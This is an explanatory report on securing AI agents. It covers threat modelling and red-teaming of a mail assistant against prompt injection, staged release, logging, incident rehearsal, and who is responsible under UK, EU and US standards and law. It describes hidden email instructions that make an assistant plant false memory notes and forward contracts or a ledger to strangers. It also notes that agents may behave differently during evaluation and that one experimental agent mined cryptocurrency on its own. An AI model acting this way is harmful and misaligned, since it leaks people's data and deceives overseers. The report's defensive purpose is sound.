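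The agencies' argument depends largely on the limits of current security tests for agents, which they consider unreliable because results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. If an organisation cannot tell how likely an agent is to fail, it makes sense to limit the damage a failure could do. The agencies also suggest looking for alternatives, such as dropping a process that has little value.

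The main argument for going further is that much of the work people want to hand over to agents involves private mail, customer records or company code. A strict rule may also push staff towards tools that nobody monitors. NCSC-IE found that half the organisations in its small survey offered cloud-based language models to only some of their staff. It warns that a gap between approved and actual use increases shadow AI. Restrictions on an agent can make some sensitive work much less dangerous.

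The agencies' advice is a sound starting point, but an organisation should judge risk by an agent's access as well as its task. An assistant that summarises today's email and can also send messages meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. If it can only display the summary, in a window that loads no outside images or links, it no longer meets the third. The NCSC advises that if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions, the agent is not ready for deployment.

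### Modelling the threats to a mail assistant

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack, what an attacker might want from a system and how they could get it. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, helps with this. It groups attackers' techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages of an attack. For each tactic, a team can ask how it would apply to an agent in its inventory.

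| ATLAS tactic | What an attacker could do to the mail assistant | What the organisation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn from an automatic reply that an assistant reads the mailbox | Assume that attackers know |
| Execution | Send an email whose hidden text the model follows | Test the assistant with hostile emails |
| Persistence | Make the assistant save a false note about where contracts go | Record the source of every note and review new ones |
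| Collection | Make it search the shared folder for contracts | Remove access to the folder, or limit it to a few files |
| Exfiltration | Make it email the contracts to an outside address | Hold messages to new outside recipients for approval |

The team can use the table to decide where to focus its effort. Reviewing notes would prevent a later theft but not an immediate one. Removing access to the folder would protect the contracts stored there, but not those attached to old emails. Holding outgoing messages for approval would cover both, provided that email is the assistant's only way to send data out and the approver checks them carefully.

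ATLAS is a checklist, so it can miss attacks nobody has added. ASD's ACSC warned in May 2026 that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models focus on weaknesses in the models and may not fully cover attacks unique to agents. A team can partly fill this gap by applying David C's rule and asking what a hostile stranger could do with each tool in the inventory.

### What a red team should vary

For an organisation's red team, one hostile email that fails once is a poor test, because a small change in conditions can change the result. For the mail assistant, the team should vary at least four things:

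- **Tools.** An attack that fails when the assistant can only send email may work once someone adds a calendar or a web browser.
- **Data sources.** The same instruction could arrive in the body of an email, an attachment or a document in the shared folder.
- **Memory.** The team should test the assistant with an empty memory and with a false note already planted. It should also attack in one session and check for effects in a later one.
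- **Number of attempts.** A model can respond differently to identical text, so the team should repeat each attack, and also revise it after each failure as a real attacker would.

Testing every combination of two sets of tools, three data sources and two memory states gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. If the team tries each of ten attack texts 20 times in every condition, it would need 2,400 runs, which software can carry out on a copy of the system with a fake mailbox.

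If an attack fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 14%. This limit comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail, to 5% and solving for the success rate *p*. When *n* is large, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 straight failures to bring it down to 1%. The team could use 300 attempts for the most dangerous conditions, such as when an assistant that can send messages reads an outside email. The limit applies only to the attack as tested, not to improved versions of it.

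ASD's ACSC also recommends varying the model, the agent's autonomy and whether other agents are present. It warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a fake mailbox should look real.

The team needs to repeat the tests after each significant change. NCSC-IE gives the example of the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, Tessa, which gave harmful dieting advice after a move to generative AI in 2023. NCSC-IE attributes this to insufficient testing after the update. Nobody attacked Tessa, but an update can also unexpectedly weaken an agent's resistance to injected text.

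### Releasing the agent in stages

Red teams miss things, so the agencies recommend giving an agent access and autonomy gradually. The mail assistant could go through four stages:

1. It works on a fake mailbox, and the red team attacks it.
2. A few volunteers let it read and summarise their mail, but it cannot send anything or open the shared folder.
3. It also drafts replies, which the volunteers check and send themselves.
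4. It sends routine replies to colleagues without asking, while messages to anyone outside the company still need approval.

Before each stage, the organisation should decide what would stop the release or send the assistant back a stage. It also needs to keep earlier versions of the model settings, prompts and tools so it can undo a bad change.

A month without incidents in stage 2 would show that the assistant can handle ordinary mail, but it would be little evidence that the assistant can resist attacks, since there may not have been any. The decision to move to the next stage should therefore also depend on new red-team tests with the tools that stage adds. Some organisations may reasonably stop at stage 3, where the assistant saves much of the typing but cannot send anything itself.

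### Keeping records and noticing trouble

When something goes wrong, investigators need more than a list of the assistant's sent messages, because they have to connect an action to the text that led to it.

| What investigators ask | What the organisation needs to have recorded |
|---|---|
| What did the model have before it? | The text in the context window, with the source of each part |
| What did it try to do? | Every tool call with its full details, including calls that failed |
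| Who allowed it? | The permission decision, and any approval with the text the approver saw |
| What happened next? | The result of each call, and the mail server's own record |
| What might it do later? | Every change to memory, with its source and time |
| Which system was it? | The agent's identity and the versions of its model, prompt and tools |

Investigators cannot just run the assistant again to find out what happened, because it may act differently on the same text. The records also have to distinguish the agent's actions from its user's. More than two thirds of organisations in the 228-person survey could not clearly do this. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports a survey from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud. Only 26% of the 300 business leaders surveyed were very confident that they could prove an agent had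 caused an incident.

Complete logs would take up a lot of space and contain copies of private emails. The organisation can save space by storing each document once and referring to it by its hash. It should also restrict access to the logs and delete them after a fixed period, or they will become another target for theft.

#### Failed tool calls as a warning

Suppose hidden text tells the assistant to open the payroll folder, which it has no permission to read. The harness refuses the call, so no data leaks, but the log shows that something prompted the attempt. If the assistant is normally refused twice a week but is refused nine times in the ten minutes after reading one email, someone should check that email before the attacker finds an action the harness allows. ASD's ACSC recommends prioritising cases where a safeguard was triggered or a reviewer refused an action.

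Most failed tool calls will have innocent causes, such as an expired credential or a file name that the model invented. The harness should record why each call failed so that staff can distinguish refused permissions from technical errors. An attack that uses only permitted actions produces no refusals, so the mail assistant could forward contracts without triggering this warning.

Monitoring also has to cover successful actions. Organisations can learn what an agent normally does and look for departures, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reports that many teams struggle to establish what is normal. A fixed rule avoids this problem. For example, the organisation could raise an alarm whenever the assistant sends an attachment to a new outside address.

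Ordinary network monitoring can help too. NCSC-IE describes an experimental agent that began mining cryptocurrency with no attacker involved. Its developers discovered this from unusual network traffic.

An alarm is most useful if it triggers an immediate response. ASD's ACSC recommends automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In the 418-person survey, only 11% of respondents said they would automatically block an agent's action outside its scope, while 38% required human approval and 24% required a log entry. Most respondents (59%) also reported periodic monitoring. If the organisation checked weekly, it might learn of the forwarded contracts several days late.

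### Rehearsing an incident

*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations had run no exercises for AI incidents and only 3% had mature written procedures. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, counted AI-written phishing as an AI incident, so even organisations that had run exercises may not have rehearsed the failure of an agent.

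In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% of more than 3,400 professionals did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting one down. Some respondents work in auditing or privacy, so their colleagues may know. Many UK businesses are also poorly prepared for cyber incidents in general. Only 25% have a formal response plan, though 76% of large ones do.

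For a rehearsal, suppose the mail assistant reads a hostile message at 9:00 and forwards 12 contracts to an outside address. At 9:20 the employee notices the messages in the sent folder and calls the IT duty desk. The team then works through six steps:

1. **Stop the assistant.** The duty officer pauses the harness without waiting for a diagnosis and cancels any scheduled messages. Typing "stop" into the chat is not enough, because it only adds text to the context window. The team copies the context window, memory and logs before anyone restarts the system or deletes anything.
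2. **Revoke its credentials.** The team cancels both tokens and all open sessions. Changing the employee's password might leave the tokens working. The team also looks for anything the assistant set up that would keep working without it, such as a rule that forwards all new mail. If the contracts contained passwords or keys, it replaces those as well.
3. **Establish what it read and sent.** Starting from the first forwarded contract, investigators work back through the text that was in the context window. They compare the assistant's log with the mail server's records, in case either is incomplete. They then search other mailboxes for the hostile message and quarantine every copy, or the assistant could read it again after the restart.
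4. **Clear its memory.** The team restores the notes as they were before the hostile message arrived. An earlier message may have planted a note that helped the attack, so investigators check the sources of older notes too. If the notes have no recorded sources, it is safer to delete them all. Any other agent that used the assistant's output needs the same check.
5. **Notify those affected.** The company tells the customers and suppliers whose contracts leaked, says what it has confirmed, and does not promise that the recipient has deleted the files. It also informs the assistant's maker, and its lawyers check whether it has a legal duty to report the incident.
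6. **Decide when to restart.** A named person makes this decision, using criteria agreed before the incident. The red team first tries the original message and many variations on a repaired copy. The assistant then returns to stage 3, where it can only draft. Going back to last week's version would help only if a change made since then had caused the weakness.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out similar stages for agents that act without instruction, but does not cover attacks such as prompt injection.

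Organisers can make the exercise more realistic by announcing that the assistant's owner is on holiday or that an hour of logs is missing. They should also time each step. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the company Trellix, the average time for detection and response was 15 hours, according to *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026). The team in the rehearsal could finish the first two steps within half an hour of the theft and still lose all 12 contracts, because the assistant sent them in seconds. A fast response prevents further losses, but only a control that acts before sending, such as requiring approval for new outside recipients, could have protected those contracts.

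A second exercise could copy EchoLeak, which sent data out in the web address of an image. Neither the sent folder nor the mail server would then have a record of the theft. The team would have to look for the leak in the assistant's answers and in logs of the web addresses that the employee's browser requested, and might find that the organisation had not kept these records.

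## Who is responsible under standards and law

When an agent leaks a company's files, several businesses may have played a part. Under secure by design, the maker is responsible for its customers' security. The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility, and its June 2026 brief divides the work among developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, the outside services that agents interact with, and users.

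### The case for each approach

Makers know how their products work, and one fix can protect every customer, as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did. A maker that is liable for its customers' losses also has a reason to spend money on preventing them.

The Forum wants security guidance to match the parts of the system that each party controls, because no single company controls a whole agent. A model's developer, for example, doesn't know which mailbox a customer will connect to it. The Forum also argues that the damage from a failure grows with the permissions the user has granted, and that some users are more skilled and more willing to take risks than others.

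"The maker" is hard to identify when one company trains the model, another builds the harness and a third supplies a connector. Sharing responsibility avoids that problem, but the Forum mostly lists what each party *can* do. For example, developers "can anticipate" how customers will use their models, and deployers "can draw on" established controls. The brief does not settle who is responsible for the loss if they fail to do these things.

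### One leak with several causes

Suppose a construction firm buys an email assistant from a vendor that built it on another company's model. The firm adds a connector to its accounting service so that the assistant can look up invoices. The office manager gets tired of approval requests and turns them off. A stranger then sends the firm an email containing a hidden instruction to send back every customer's bank details. The model follows the instruction, the connector returns the whole ledger, and the assistant emails it to the stranger.

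| Party | Its part in the leak | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model obeyed a stranger | Trained the model further, and told the vendor how often such attacks still work |
| Assistant's vendor | One setting turned off approval for every message | Kept approval for new outside recipients, whatever the setting |
| Connector's supplier | The connector gave access to the whole ledger or nothing | Offered access to one invoice at a time |
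| Building firm | It connected the ledger and turned off approval | Left approval on, or used a connector with narrower access |

Under the Forum's approach, all four share responsibility, and the firm's share is substantial because it granted the access. Under secure by design, an investigator would first ask why the vendor let one click remove the last safeguard. The vendor's responsibility would depend partly on how it had designed approval. If requests were rare and the setting came with a clear warning, the manager made an informed choice. If the assistant requested approval 50 times a day, the vendor should have expected people to turn it off.

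The vendor best fits the term "the maker" here. It chose the model and decided which connectors and settings to allow. Its code could also have held the message even after the model, the connector and the manager had all failed. The model developer could not have guaranteed that the model would ignore the email. The firm is still responsible for connecting a ledger when the assistant needed only a few invoices, if it could have found a narrower connector.

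### From a UK code to a European standard

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. In April, the European standards body ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later developed it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that the standard builds on the UK code and the 2023 joint guidelines. According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

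The standard has 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. It defines five roles, and one organisation can hold several.

| Role | Who holds it | In the building firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever creates or adapts an AI model or system | The model developer and the assistant's vendor |
| System operator | Whoever deploys or maintains the system in their infrastructure | The building firm, and perhaps the vendor |
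| Data custodian | Whoever controls permissions for the data the system uses | The building firm, and perhaps the accounting service |
| End-user | Employees and consumers who use the system | The office manager |
| Affected entity | People and technologies that the system does not directly affect | Perhaps the customers whose details leaked |

The standard gives the connector's supplier no clear role unless the supplier also counts as a data custodian. It covers such suppliers indirectly, by requiring developers and operators to assess the risks of any outside component they use.

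Some of the mandatory provisions are specific enough for an outsider to check:

| Provision | What it requires | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6 | An AI system has only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and someone has assessed their risks | Compare the connector's permissions with the assistant's tasks, and ask for the assessment |
| 5.2.2-4 | Developers and operators publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Look for the policy |
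| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers release hashes for model components they make available to others | Recalculate the hashes and compare them |
| 5.4.2-1 | Operators log what the system and its users do | Pick one sent email and ask for its log entries |

The first provision would have exposed the problem with the ledger before the leak. Others are much harder to check, such as the requirement that developers and operators ensure systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Adaptive attacks have broken most published defences against prompt injection, so a test could easily show that a system fails this requirement but could never prove that it passes.

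The standard also requires a developer to tell system operators about threats it cannot remove, and operators must then tell end-users. ETSI recommends that these warnings describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. This combines the two approaches, because the developer has to fix what it can and customers learn which risks remain. The assistant's vendor could not use a warning to excuse a setting it could have changed, since the provision applies only to threats the developer cannot resolve.

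The standard mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but has no provisions specifically about agents or their tools. Its examples of attacks that threat modelling should address are data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about training data. The rule on permissions still applies to agents, because agents access other systems through their tools.

### Drafts and consultations in the United States

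NIST is adapting its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It invited comments until 30 January 2026 to inform a first full public draft.

The profile covers securing AI systems against attack, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks carried out with AI. It helps organisations decide which recommendations in existing frameworks matter most for AI, and does not replace those frameworks. NIST is also preparing more detailed sets of security controls for AI systems. The framework behind the profile is voluntary, as is NIST SP 800-218A, NIST's earlier supplement for AI developers.

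NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a separate programme for AI agents on 17 February 2026 (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), CAISI will help industry develop standards and promote US leadership in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agents' security and identity.

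The programme began with consultations. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), comments on securing agents were due by 9 March and comments on a paper about agents' identity by 2 April. CAISI also planned listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI, including in finance. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a policy tracker's entry from that spring, lists the programme as "under deliberation". The initiative is therefore a plan to produce standards rather than a standard that companies can follow. Pillsbury suggests that its results could later influence government purchasing and supervision, which would give voluntary standards more force.

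American organisations have some finished guidance on agents, including the joint advice from May 2026 and the incident practices that NIST and two other agencies published in October, but neither of these is binding.

### The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

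Article 15 does not mention agents, tools or prompt injection, but its general duty is broad enough to cover a hidden instruction that changes what a system does. Its main limit is that it applies only to high-risk systems. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so Article 15 would normally cover the system that scores CVs. It would not normally cover the building firm's email assistant, even though the assistant can do more damage by sending a file.

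These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, regulators presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.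 EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised one under the Act, so a company that follows it gets useful guidance but is not presumed to comply with Article 15.

Compliance is difficult to judge without such standards. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists several points that require assessment in context, such as whether a system's cybersecurity protections are strong and appropriate. A provider that misjudges its compliance could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

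Agents make the assessment harder because their behaviour can change after release. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An organisation needs a similar inventory for its own security, but a provider may not know what its customers will connect to the agent.

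A customer can also take on the provider's duties. ETSI notes that a system operator may count as a provider under the Act if it changes the system. An employer that adds tools to a recruitment agent it bought would therefore need to check whether this makes it a provider.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to making secure by design a legal duty. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists enforcing secure-by-design principles among the law's main objectives. The law applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements". According to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, this category covers hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network. An agent sold as software would fit that description whether or not its use is high-risk.

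Manufacturers must build security into the planning, design, development and maintenance of these products, and handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), they must report within 24 hours, and the duty covers products already on the market. In July, the European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance, which authorities will probably consult.

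If the email assistant and the connector are both products under this law, the vendor and the supplier each have duties as manufacturers. The building firm has no such duties because it only uses the products. The law therefore settles much of the dispute by placing responsibility on the manufacturers, although it may still be hard to decide whose product was at fault.

The reporting duty has a significant gap for prompt injection. It covers vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, so a case like EchoLeak, with no known malicious use, would not trigger it. Because every current language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, it is also unclear whether manufacturers should count every successful injection as an exploited vulnerability or only those that depend on a particular flaw in the product, such as a faulty link filter.

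### A common place to put the controls

The Agent Control Standard is more technical than these laws and applies only to agents. OWASP announced it in September 2026, but its GenAI Security Project (2026) received the standard as a donation rather than writing it. The security company Zenity had launched it at its own conference on 27 May. Zenity also commissioned one of the surveys of agent incidents.

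The Agent Control Standard defines hooks, which are points where an agent's software pauses so that a separate program can check the next step. Its launch announcement lists hooks for when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to action, stores a memory, runs code or starts a subagent. The checking program can allow, deny or modify the step. In the building firm's case, a check before the email went out could have blocked the message or removed the ledger.

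Two other parts of the standard cover records of what an agent did and up-to-date lists of its components. These parts extend existing formats, including CycloneDX and SPDX for component lists.

A common set of hooks would let an organisation write a rule once and apply it to agents from different makers. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* calls such rules "portable across agent frameworks". But the hooks work only if the makers build them in, and someone still has to write good rules. A fixed rule about recipients is a deterministic control, but if the checking program uses a language model to judge each step, the control is probabilistic, even though ordinary code enforces the model's verdict.

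The launch announcement promises that no single company controls the standard. Futurum's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* observed after the launch that the project was early and still centred on Zenity. The donation to OWASP may broaden its support. Futurum also warns against confusing the standard with Microsoft's similarly named Agent Control Specification.

### What binds whom

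| Instrument | Is it binding? | Who checks? | Does it address agents with tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and EN 304 223 | No, unless a contract requires it | The organisation, its customers or a hired assessor, with the help of ETSI's assessment guidance | The standard covers AI models and systems, including their permissions on other systems, but does not name agents |
| Cyber AI Profile | No | The organisation using it | It covers AI systems in general |
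| AI Agent Standards Initiative | No | Nobody, since it is a programme of work | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office in some cases | It covers high-risk systems, which can include agents, but does not name them |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for reporting since September 2026 and mostly from December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities, and independent assessors for some products | It covers connected products, which can include agents |
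| Agent Control Standard | No | The organisation using it | Yes |

The two documents written for agents are voluntary, and the two laws cover agents only as part of a wider category. Regulators will therefore have to decide what "appropriate" security means for a product that strangers can influence by email. They could borrow from the voluntary standards, for example by expecting code to check each tool call. Buyers can act sooner by writing requirements such as ETSI's rule on permissions into their contracts.

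### Whether such duties change practice

It is too early to judge the two EU laws by their results. Nobody has yet had to comply with Article 15. Some companies may have prepared for its original date of August 2026, but the postponement gave them at least 16 more months. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty had applied for less than three months by early December 2026.

The UK's voluntary code has existed for longer. In the government's survey from late 2025, only about a quarter of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had AI security practices. This figure alone cannot show whether the code had any effect. That would require comparable figures from before the code, or from similar businesses that had never heard of it.

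The software industry's slow response to SQL injection gives some reason to doubt that advice alone is enough, though a legal duty might not have worked faster. The Cyber Resilience Act may eventually provide better evidence, but the number of reports will be a poor measure of its success. Reports could rise because manufacturers are looking harder for attacks, even if their products are becoming safer. Better measures would be how long manufacturers take to fix reported flaws and how many agents ship with narrow permissions by default.
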